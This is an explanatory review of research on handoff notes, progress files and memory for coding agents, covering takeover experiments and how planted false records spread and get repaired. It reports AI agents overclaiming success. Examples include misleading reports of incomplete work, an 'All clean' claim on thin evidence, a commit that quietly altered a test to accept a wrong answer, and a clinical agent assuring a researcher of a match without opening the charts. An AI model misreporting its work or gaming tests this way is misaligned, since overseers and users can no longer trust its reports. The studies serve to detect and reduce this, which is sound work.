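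Developers recognize the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic scores false completion claims in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from other agents to the user without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work by GPT-5.6, and the independent evaluator METR also reports that models overclaim. After o3 made false claims about its actions, OpenAI began to reward honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. We can't tell whether this training helped without a version that lacked it for comparison.

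### Evidence, approvals and memory

Anthropic advises having the agent show evidence, such as test output or a screenshot. This is especially useful to returning users, who can review the evidence for sessions they did not watch. Reviewing it is also faster than repeating the check.

Evidence in the notes works best if the user can interpret it. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent reported "All clean" after a code checker printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line confirms only that the checker ran, but a user who doesn't know the tool might find it reassuring. A screenshot would be clearer to most people if the problem is visible.

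A plain statement of what the evidence covers can help the user as much as the output. One agent tested a plug-in with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plug-in hung on the next attempt. The study suggests reporting that the isolated test passed and that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

Requests for approval need similar restraint. Anthropic warns that after the tenth request, users are just clicking through, so a note with 30 approval requests may get very little review. It makes more sense to put the few decisions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse at the top. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and more than half wanted autonomy to be bounded, observable and reversible before they would grant more of it. Claude Code can restore files to an earlier checkpoint, but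 only if the agent changed them with its editing tools, so the note should list any actions the user can't undo this way.

Users can also review the changes that Anthropic's "dreaming" process proposes to an agent's memory before they take effect. They can easily catch an invented preference, such as "the customer wants weekly reports", which no test could disprove. They are less able to judge a technical lesson drawn from dozens of sessions they never read, unless each proposed memory links to its source. Users may also accept a long list of proposed memories without reading it, as they may with a long list of approval requests.

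### Whether the notes preserve common ground

Notes can give the returning user the same facts the agent has. For example, a user who reads that two tests are disabled can act on that. But common ground also requires each side to know that the other has these facts, and a file can't establish that by itself.

If the user never opens the file, the agent may take their silence for agreement, and in later sessions it could turn "the user did not object" into "the user approved". The record should therefore separate decisions the user confirmed from those that received no reply, and include the date and the user's words for each confirmation.

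Reading the file may not be enough either. Tang and colleagues found that agents misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes, and in 44.10% of those the request had left out something important. In one, the developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages of results with controls to move between them, but the agent built a list that loaded more results as the user scrolled.

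Suppose the agent had written "Pagination: done, all tests pass". The tests could really have passed, because the agent would have written them for the scrolling list. The user would have recognized their own word, and both sides would have become more confident that they understood each other. "More results load as you scroll down" would have exposed the misunderstanding immediately. A note to the user should therefore describe the observable result, not just repeat the request.

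Knowing facts about the work is also not enough to understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who used an agent to write code with people who wrote it themselves with help from a chatbot. Both groups answered questions about their code and did a follow-up task without an agent. Agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding. The study didn't test whether better notes would have reduced the harm, but reading a list of changes seems unlikely to replace the experience of making them.

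To check the goal itself, asking the user is more reliable than reporting to them. Anthropic suggests having Claude interview the user before it starts a large feature, and an agent can do the same when the user returns. The user in the example would probably say yes to "Is pagination all right?", but the agent could use the answer to "Should people click to the next page, or should results load as they scroll?"

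## Controlled experiments on taking over interrupted work

Anthropic and OpenAI changed several parts of their harnesses at once, so their reports can't show how much the notes contributed. An experiment can isolate the effect of the notes by stopping an agent partway through a task and having several successors continue from identical copies of the code, each with different information. KC and Budathoki ran such an experiment in June 2026. They use "handoff debt" to mean the extra work a successor has to do because its predecessor's work is unclear or incomplete.

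### Identical code, different notes

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming agents that refines the original SWE-bench to make scoring more reliable. Each task consists of a real problem report from a public software project and a copy of the project from before anyone fixed the problem. The agent edits the code, and it has solved the task if the edited code passes tests that the agent hasn't seen. KC and Budathoki drew 75 tasks at random from two difficulty levels, tasks estimated to take a person 15 minutes to one hour and tasks estimated to take one to four hours.

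The predecessor ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The experiment interrupted it at up to three points in each task:

- after its first edit to the source code (75 handoff points)
- after the first result of a test or similar check on an edit (75)
- after its first edit following a failed check (31, because many runs never reached this point).

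At each of these 181 points, the software froze the project and a successor took over with one of four "views" of the earlier work:

- **Repository only:** the code and the original task.
- **Raw trace:** the same, plus the log of everything the predecessor had done.
- **Summary notes:** the code and task, plus a summary in free prose.
- **Structured notes:** the code and task, plus a note with fixed fields.

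The successors ran on Qwen again, Gemma 4 31B or Devstral Small 2 24B. Testing each of the 181 handoff points with every combination of the four views and three models took 2,172 runs.

Software filled in half of the 14 fields in the structured note:

| Filled in by software | Written by the predecessor's model |
|---|---|
| Whether and how the project has changed | Understanding of the problem |
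| Changed source files | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Outcome of checks since the latest change | Failures and error messages |
| Latest command used for a check | Remaining uncertainty |
| Evidence from the latest check | What may need to be undone |
| Label for the state of the work | Recommended next action |

The label is something like "unresolved; needs completion", and KC and Budathoki don't explain how the software assigned it. They say the notes contain no hidden tests, but if the label depended on the results of those tests, it would have revealed whether the work was finished, which a real predecessor cannot know for certain.

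In this experiment, the predecessor's model wrote both kinds of notes from the log after the interruption. Agents normally write notes from whatever is still in their context, so these notes may be better than most.

### Less work, but only slightly more success

KC and Budathoki measured effort in agent events and prompt tokens. Agent events are the model's actions and the results its tools return. Prompt tokens are all the text the harness sends to the model over the whole run. The harness resends the context at every step, so the same text is counted many times.

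| Successor | View | Tasks solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
| | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 million |
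| | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Giving successors any information about the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. When Qwen successors repeated 40 of the takeovers three times, events fell by 43% to 59%. The raw trace also reduced events in all nine predecessor-successor pairings of the three models.

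These figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes. However, reading a typical log once would take roughly 20,000 tokens, which is small compared with savings of at least 400,000 per takeover.

The effect on success was less consistent. The raw trace raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Notes raised it by a statistically significant amount only for Devstral, by 9.4 points with summaries and 10.5 with structured notes. KC and Budathoki made nine such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Under a strict correction, only the three gains for Devstral would remain significant.

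Handoff notes may reduce repeated work more than they raise success rates, because many failures have little to do with missing information. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested standing files of project information, similar to CLAUDE.md, with two leading agents on 17 real tasks. The files made no measurable difference to correctness, and the study attributed failures to a lack of coding skill rather than missing knowledge about the project. Handoff notes differ in that they describe work in progress, but they have the same limitation. A note can save the next agent from searching for a faulty function again, but it doesn't help much if the agent can't work out how to fix it.

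The raw trace did best on events and success, but its median opening prompt was nearly nine times as long as with notes. For Gemma and Devstral, the trace still used the fewest tokens in total because the successor explored less. The longest opening prompt reached 471,000 characters (over 100,000 tokens) after only part of one task, so this method works only for short jobs.

### Where notes helped and where they hurt

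Successors with only the code needed the most events when the predecessor had seen a check fail and made a first repair. The median was 122 events with Qwen, 63 with Gemma and 191 with Devstral. These successors could see the changed file but not which check had failed or why the predecessor had made the change. Structured notes at this point raised the share of solved tasks by 9.7 percentage points for Qwen and 16.1 for Devstral, but made no difference for Gemma. After the first edit but before any check, structured notes had little effect, ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 4, probably because the predecessor had not yet learned much.

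Gemma did slightly worse on unfinished work when it had notes. Of 110 such handoffs, it solved 19 with only the code, 18 with structured notes and 17 with summaries. These differences could easily be due to chance, but KC and Budathoki also read individual runs and found ways the notes did harm. Some notes described the work in general terms but left out an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. In other runs, the successor relied on its predecessor's interpretation and continued in an unproductive direction instead of checking the code.

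In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the predecessor had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. Devstral broke it in 14 of these cases when given only the code, in 4 with structured notes and in 1 with a summary. Leaving finished work alone therefore accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks that Devstral solved with summaries, and 10 of the 19 with structured notes. A note that wrongly described broken code as finished might have discouraged repairs just as effectively.

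### Fixed fields or free prose

Structured notes did not clearly beat free-form summaries. The two formats differed by one solved task out of 181 for Qwen, one for Gemma and two for Devstral, and successors with summaries needed slightly fewer events. In one case, only the successor with structured notes solved the task, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial repair. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the checks had passed. The successor given that note failed, while the successors given the summary or the raw trace succeeded.

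The case for fixed fields therefore rests on practical advantages. They limit the length of a note and let a person or program quickly find the latest check or notice an empty field. The length limit is an advantage only over the raw trace, since summaries were just as short in this experiment. KC and Budathoki did not test whether people found the structured notes easier to inspect.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for structure. The study gave GPT-5.4 different accounts of the same earlier work on 739 artificial tasks and counted how often the model met every requirement. The three shorter accounts had about the same length limit.

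| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Structured notes | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |

The comparison gave structured notes two unfair advantages. The length limit cut some summaries short, and for tasks about unfinished file work, only the model preparing the structured notes knew which fields the successor's answer had to contain. On 429 tasks with neither problem, the average share of requirements met was still about 3 percentage points higher with structured notes.

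The tasks may also favor fixed fields. The successor often had to report the state of the work, for example whether an order had a new delivery address, and in the file-work tasks it never edited a file. Notes arranged in fields already resemble such a report. It's less obvious that they would help an agent repair code, and the much smaller differences in the takeover experiment suggest that they might not.

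The result also depends on the scoring. Under the main rules, all six models Li and colleagues tested met every requirement more often with structured notes than with a recent transcript of the same length. When the order status in the successor's answer also had to match, five of the six did worse with structured notes, though only one of those differences was clearly larger than chance would explain.

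The advantage of structured notes over a recent transcript is easier to explain when the successor has to find relevant code, because the notes retained 93% of the relevant file paths from the earlier work, compared with 12.6% for the transcript. All six models located the code more accurately with the structured notes.

Including a fact in the notes doesn't ensure that the successor acts on it. Li and colleagues examined 114 continuations with structured notes that recorded a completed address update, and in two of them the successor made the update again. This is rare, but repeating a payment or a file deletion could be harmful, so the harness should block it.

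### Whether the benefit extends to stronger models

The takeover experiment used models of 24 to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Its tasks were short, each run involved a single handoff, and the notes contained no planted false statements. All successors were told to check the notes, so the experiment doesn't measure how readily an agent believes a note without that instruction.

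*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a much stronger successor, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers stopped successful runs on 96 programming tasks after 25%, 50% or 75% of the work. Twelve models summarized the work so far, and Opus 4.8 continued from the partly finished code with either one of the summaries or no history. It also tried the tasks from the original code with no history.

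| Work done at the interruption | Original code, no history | Partly finished code, no history | Partly finished code with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The percentages are the share of tasks solved, and the last column gives the average over the twelve writers. Much of the progress was preserved in the code itself. A summary made little difference when work was interrupted a quarter of the way through, but added more than 14 percentage points at the later stages. This agrees with the weak effect of structured notes after the first edit in the takeover experiment.

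On web search tasks, summaries added 26 to 27 points at every stage. Earlier searches leave no partly finished product to inspect, so the successor can learn about them only from the summary. Good notes therefore probably matter more for research than for programming.

The strict limit on actions helps explain why summaries had such a large effect on success. Chen and colleagues gave the successor only as many further actions as the original run had needed. When it had a summary, 92% of its failures on programming tasks came from running out of actions. KC and Budathoki allowed up to 500 steps, so a successor without notes could usually make up for lost information with extra work. Losing the same information may therefore have caused failures under Chen and colleagues' limit but extra work under KC and Budathoki's.

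The exact percentages also depend on the choice of tasks and the length of the summaries. The test included only tasks that Opus 4.8 had solved in all three attempts, and each row covers a different group of about 32 tasks. The summaries were about a tenth as long as the history. For programming tasks, this meant a few hundred tokens, much less than a typical progress file.

### Continuing, restarting and switching tasks

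A long conversation can also hurt an agent's performance. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared an agent that kept resuming its old conversation with a chain of fresh sessions that inherited its code. The agents worked for up to 20 hours to rebuild three difficult programs. The fresh sessions made faster early progress on all three programs with both generations of GPT models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they also finished clearly ahead on one program, a tool for comparing versions of a file. The agent with the old conversation tended to keep making small changes to the same code with little improvement.

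Resets can therefore still be useful with recent models, even though Anthropic dropped them from its own harness. But the agents could run a finished copy of the program they were rebuilding and compare its output with their own, so a fresh session could find out what was missing without reading a note. This is impossible in most projects. Three tasks are also too few to show how often a reset would help.

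An agent can also lose its place without a reset. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 200 programming tasks, either without interruption or while switching between the main task and four other unfinished tasks from the same project. Each task had its own copy of the code, so work on one could not overwrite another. Across seven agents, switching lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had already done.

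Adding short summaries of each task's state and selecting only the relevant history raised the share of solved tasks by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points in one harness, OpenCode. The experiment introduced both changes together, so the summaries alone may have had a smaller effect. The researchers used earlier results to help select the tasks, so the average loss from switching might differ in everyday work.

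Compaction has mixed effects compared with keeping the full history. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents. With compaction, GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher on one benchmark, but among agents that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. Runs with compaction also made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls, so a shorter context did not necessarily make the work cheaper.

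### Linking notes to the code they describe

A successor also needs to know which earlier checks still apply after the project has changed. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) tested this with generated projects in which an agent maintained a TypeScript copy of a Python program. An earlier session had verified 96 claims about the copy's behavior. When a new version of the Python program arrived, the agent had to decide which claims it could no longer support. The correct answer was 14 to 18 of them, depending on the project.

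One group of agents had no record of the earlier checks. A second had prose notes on what the earlier session had checked and where. A third had a record with a digital fingerprint of the exact content behind each check, so software could detect any change. The researchers scored the agents from 0 to 1, rewarding them for finding the affected claims and penalizing false alarms.

| Median score over seven projects | No record | Prose notes | Record with fingerprints |
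|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.286 | 0.270 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

The prose notes were complete and correct, but they were no better than having no record because they showed that a check had taken place but left out the values it depended on. Sonnet usually managed without fingerprints by comparing the new program with the data in its own copy, which still reflected the earlier version. Haiku could have done the same but rarely succeeded.

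In 13 of the 14 sessions in the fingerprint group, the agent's list of doubtful claims was identical to the software's list. In the remaining session, Haiku received a correct list but rejected most of it and found only 22% of the affected claims. The result therefore supports having software compare versions more than it supports any particular way of writing notes. Each combination of model, project and record also ran only once, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between runs.

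Finding stale claims is also much easier than fixing the code. With fingerprints, Haiku repaired a median of 10% of the failures it could have fixed. In one session, it correctly identified all 17 affected behaviors, then rewrote the data file and changed the order of an operation. The program passed 520 of 576 tests before those edits and none afterwards.

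## Experiments that trace a false note into later work

The takeover experiments compared different kinds of notes without planted errors. To find out what a false note does, researchers plant one error in what an agent has stored and track its effect. They start with a system that answers a question correctly, change the stored fact, let the system continue working, and ask the question again. They also run a control without the error, because a model's answers can vary between runs even when nothing stored has been changed. They count only the difference between the two runs as the effect of the error.

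Most of these experiments use chat assistants or simulated tasks instead of programming agents, but an error has to pass through the same steps to do damage. Suppose a programming agent clicks an export button, sees a dialog box open, and checks nothing else:

1. Written: the agent records "PDF export works" in the progress file.
2. Kept: three later sessions rewrite the file, and the line survives each time.
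3. Retrieved: a successor reads the line when it starts on a related feature.
4. Believed: the successor doesn't open an exported file to check.
5. Acted on: it builds a feature that emails the exported files to customers, who receive blank pages.

Stopping the error at any one step prevents the damage. Attackers can also plant false entries, but that is a separate problem from agents writing false notes by mistake.

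### What one changed record does to later answers

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traced errors from the stored record to the final answer. The experiments used 20 sets of long conversations with text and images, in which an assistant stored what it learned in short records and merged new information into old ones. The same model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, ran the assistant, planted the errors and judged the answers.

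For each test, the researchers chose a question that the assistant had answered correctly and edited the records that held the answer. They replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one (a distortion), removed it (an omission), or only reordered the sentences (the control). The assistant then went through the rest of the conversation again and answered the question.

| | Distortions | Omissions |
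|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 133 | 130 |
| Error still in memory at the end | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 45% | 28% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 2% | 3% |
| Share of wrong answers that quoted the changed record | 97% | 62% |

Distortions therefore raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and omissions by 25. Distortions are hard to catch because answers so often quote the record. In one example, a record labeled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asked for photos of frangipani, the assistant returned the wallflower and cited the record. A user who checked the answer against the record would have found that the two matched.

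When no other record held the original fact, omissions did nearly as much harm as distortions. Omissions raised the failure rate by 59 points and distortions by 68, compared with 5 and 10 when the assistant could still find the fact elsewhere. A second source clearly helps, but this comparison exaggerates how much, because Jiang and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the assistant could still answer correctly right after the edit. The low failure rate among cases where it could is partly a result of that sorting.

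The scoring also treats all wrong answers alike. In one case, a record left out the figure "20–40%" and the assistant answered "a significant amount". That counts as a failure, but it would mislead a reader less than a false number would.

These rates measure what happens after an error enters the records, not how often errors enter them. Jiang and colleagues also examined 467 wrong answers that a smaller version of the assistant gave without planted errors, and traced 394 of them to a source. Of those 394, 18% came from mistakes in writing a record, 10% from mistakes in updating one, and 34% from problems with retrieval.

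### How errors survive rewriting

A false line can remain in a progress file after a rewrite, even when the agent has just seen evidence against it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) documented this in a text-based simulation where, after every action, a model rewrote the agent's memory using the previous memory, the action and the latest observation.

In one episode, the memory placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The simulation then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The new memory corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot. Choi and colleagues followed both claims and distinguish three patterns:

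- Persistence: the false claim about the pot survived further updates, although the agent repeatedly observed an empty pot.
- Recurrence after correction: the location was right for a while, then wrong again.
- Omission without correction: the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared, but the memory never stated that the pot was empty.

If the false note "PDF export works" disappears from a progress file without a correction, the file can look fixed, but the successor doesn't learn that export is broken or that the email feature depends on it.

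Choi and colleagues picked this episode after the fact, and their models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so it shows that these patterns occur but not how common they are. They also compared several ways of training the agents. The best one improved scores on the simulated tasks, but they did not measure whether it reduced false claims. They warn against counting errors alone, because discarding history can remove errors from a memory along with facts the agent still needs.

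Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how long an error lasts. They constructed 144 conversations of 15 turns, planted one false statement in the assistant's third reply, and followed it for the remaining 12 turns. A larger model played the user. They kept only the conversations in which the false reply put the error into memory and a correct version of the same reply did not. This left 125 conversations for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B, also a small model.

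On the next turn, the planted error raised the share of ordinary replies that contained or relied on it by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. By the last turn, the effect had fallen to 4 and 7 points. It lasted longer in the memory and in answers to a direct question about the false fact. A user could therefore see several correct replies in a row while the error was still in the memory and could reappear in response to a related question.

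Whether the error lasted also depended on the design of the memory. It gradually faded when the system rewrote its memory after every turn, but stayed when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry. An error could also persist in a progress file to which agents only add entries, because a correction at the bottom leaves the false line in place further up.

However, rewriting does not reliably remove distortions. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the assistant also merged and rewrote records, yet 80% of distortions survived. The assistant had instructions to keep existing sentences unchanged when it added new information, which protects false details as much as true ones from the gradual loss that affects repeated summaries.

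### Why successors leave a confident claim unchecked

A successor can't check everything, so how a note presents a claim may affect whether the successor checks it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested this with agents that inherited a memory and could inspect only two of the records behind it before making a decision. The critical item was a seemingly settled constraint on the decision, much like "customer data must stay in Europe".

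Agents looked up the constraint's source in about 20% of episodes when the memory stated the constraint, and in roughly 70% when the researchers removed it from the memory. The difference mattered once a newer rule had replaced the constraint, because agents that chose for themselves what to inspect then made about three in four decisions in line with the old rule.

The correct information was available the whole time, so recording provenance was not enough. An agent with only two checks has to skip something, and it is likely to skip a claim that sounds settled. Agents with more time might have found the newer rule, but real sessions also have limits. A harness could reserve some checks for the claims the next action depends on, however certain they sound.

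### When one failure becomes a rule

A note can also mislead when it reports events accurately. If a backup tool fails once because of a network fault and the agent writes "use the other tool", that advice may be bad. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) separated the quality of a decision from its outcome to test whether such advice influences a later session.

The study used 256 simulated tasks, each with two tools that did the same job. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs, the other in 50% to 70%. A script chose one of them for the previous run and assigned a success or a failure, whatever the quality of the choice. The experiment then had two steps:

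1. A model read about the previous run and wrote a lesson from it, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for agent memory.
2. A new session of the same model received the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

For comparison, other sessions received either an irrelevant note or the lesson written after the opposite outcome. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the plan and the analysis code before the main run. But language models did most of the work on the study, and no outside person had reviewed it.

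| Note given to the new session after the better tool failed | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Lesson written from that failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Irrelevant note | 0.4% |

All of these sessions had evidence that the better tool was still better. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices. Sessions chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

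The instructions for writing lessons may explain the difference. After a failure, the model had to explain why the run had failed and how to prevent this in the future, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should switch to the other backup tool when the first one fails. This is sensible advice within a single run, but the new session applied it at the start of the next run and chose the less reliable tool first.

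Adding an instruction to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the share of sessions that chose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions for successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither version clearly helped Mistral Large 4. All the failures in the study were due to chance, so we don't know whether the new instructions would make agents slower to abandon a tool that had really broken.

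Individual models differed widely from the average. With the lesson from the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so the better results could come from more careful writing, more careful reading, or both. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 pointed out that a tool with that record should fail about once in eight runs and advised keeping it.

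Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed a planted note that told them to use the worse tool without giving a reason. But when given a lesson they had drawn themselves from a chance failure, they chose the worse tool in 12.5% and 10.5% of cases, respectively. A safety test that used only planted commands would have missed this problem.

Some switches to the worse tool may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the record stated that failures were independent, so one failure gave no reason to expect another. The lesson's effect in those tasks was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 in the other half, where an agent could reasonably suspect a continuing fault. The loss in performance was also modest. If the tools succeed 88% and 60% of the time, choosing the worse one in 11.6% of runs lowers the average success rate by about 3 points.

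It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the lesson itself. The lesson mattered only when the session was also told that the previous run had failed. When told that the run had succeeded, sessions given the same lesson chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. No session received a note that repeated the failure without a lesson, so the second mention of the failure may account for part of the effect.

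### Finding an error and repairing it

An agent can repair a false record only if it notices that something is wrong. Jiang and colleagues had the assistant work backward from its own answers. It checked whether the records it had used contained the necessary facts, then searched the other records, and then earlier versions. If it found no correct version, it rewrote the record from the original conversation.

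The researchers tried this on 247 failures caused by planted errors, with up to five attempts each. From the second attempt on, the assistant had feedback that its earlier answers were wrong. It identified the stage where the error began in 67% of cases and recovered the correct answer in 62%. In many of these cases, the record was correct but the assistant had failed to retrieve it. For distortions alone, it identified the stage in 57% of cases and recovered the answer in 67%, so some retries succeeded without a correct diagnosis.

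A successor that has just opened a progress file has had no feedback, so its position is closer to the assistant's on the first attempt. On that attempt, the assistant missed two thirds of the distortions. Even after it learned that its answer was wrong, it mostly blamed its own reasoning, because the record seemed to support the answer. Searching the memory can't expose an error that every record repeats, such as "login works" copied through four versions of a file. The agent needs outside evidence, such as a failed test or an objection from the user.

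Automatic repair can also damage correct work. In ordinary use without feedback, a smaller version of the assistant corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but changed 44 of 1,244 right ones to wrong.

A false statement can also affect later work without passing through the notes. If an agent wrongly tells the user that PDF export works, the user may ask for weekly exports, and the next session will start from a request based on the error. Xiao and colleagues separated the two routes by running each conversation in four versions, with the error in only the memory, only the reply that shaped the user's next question, both, or neither. The error generally had a larger and longer-lasting effect through memory.

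They then tested repairs with Qwen2.5-7B, three turns after planting the error. Restoring the memory reduced the error's remaining effect on answers to direct questions by 70.2%, restoring the conversation reduced it by 27.5%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. These repairs used material from the error-free version of the conversation, which a real agent would not have. The results still suggest that an agent should correct the file first, then tell the user about the error so the user can reconsider any requests based on it.

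Deleting the false line is a poor correction because it leaves later readers uninformed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends naming the claim that the correction revises, keeping the work that the evidence supports, and stating what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. For the export button, this could look like:

```text
CORRECTION   "PDF export works" (session 4) was wrong.
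Still true   The export button opens a dialog box.
Affected     The email feature sends the exported files.
To do        Fix the blank pages, then open an exported file
             and save a screenshot of it.
```

### How far this applies to a code repository

Progress files have the same weakness as the memories in these experiments, because agents in later sessions treat text that a model wrote as evidence of what happened. A false note is also more likely to be read in a progress file, since a programming agent usually reads the whole file at the start of every session, while an assistant with many records may not retrieve the false one.

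An agent that takes over a code repository also has evidence that a chat assistant lacks, because it can rerun the tests. It can therefore check a claim about what the code does, as in the cases where the assistant could still find the fact elsewhere. A claim about what the user wanted, or why the previous agent rejected a design, may have no second source. For one of the two models in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, errors about the user's preferences lasted longest.

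A successor that can run tests may still miss the faults it inherits. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave five leading programming agents the original request and an unfinished project that a predecessor had submitted as complete. The project failed tests that the agents could not see. Their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch. They tended to let the inherited work define what remained to be done, and left its mistakes and gaps in place.

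Some of that drop may reflect the difficulty of repairing bad code rather than misplaced trust in it. But agents that accepted more of the inherited work had larger drops, which suggests that trust played a part. The drop occurred without a written note, and a progress file containing "all requirements complete" could make it worse.

The tests an agent inherits can also be unreliable. In one case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 took over from a weaker model that had approved a solution without reading the commit log. Fable read the log and found that a commit labeled "answers cleanup" had changed the test to accept 784 as well as the original answer, 576. Rerunning the altered test would not have revealed this change.

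In another case from the same work, an agent had to confirm that a colleague's forms matched patients' charts in a clinical study. It wrote that every recorded fall matched, and twice told the lead researcher so, without opening either of the two relevant charts. The lead researcher was due to approve the data the next morning.
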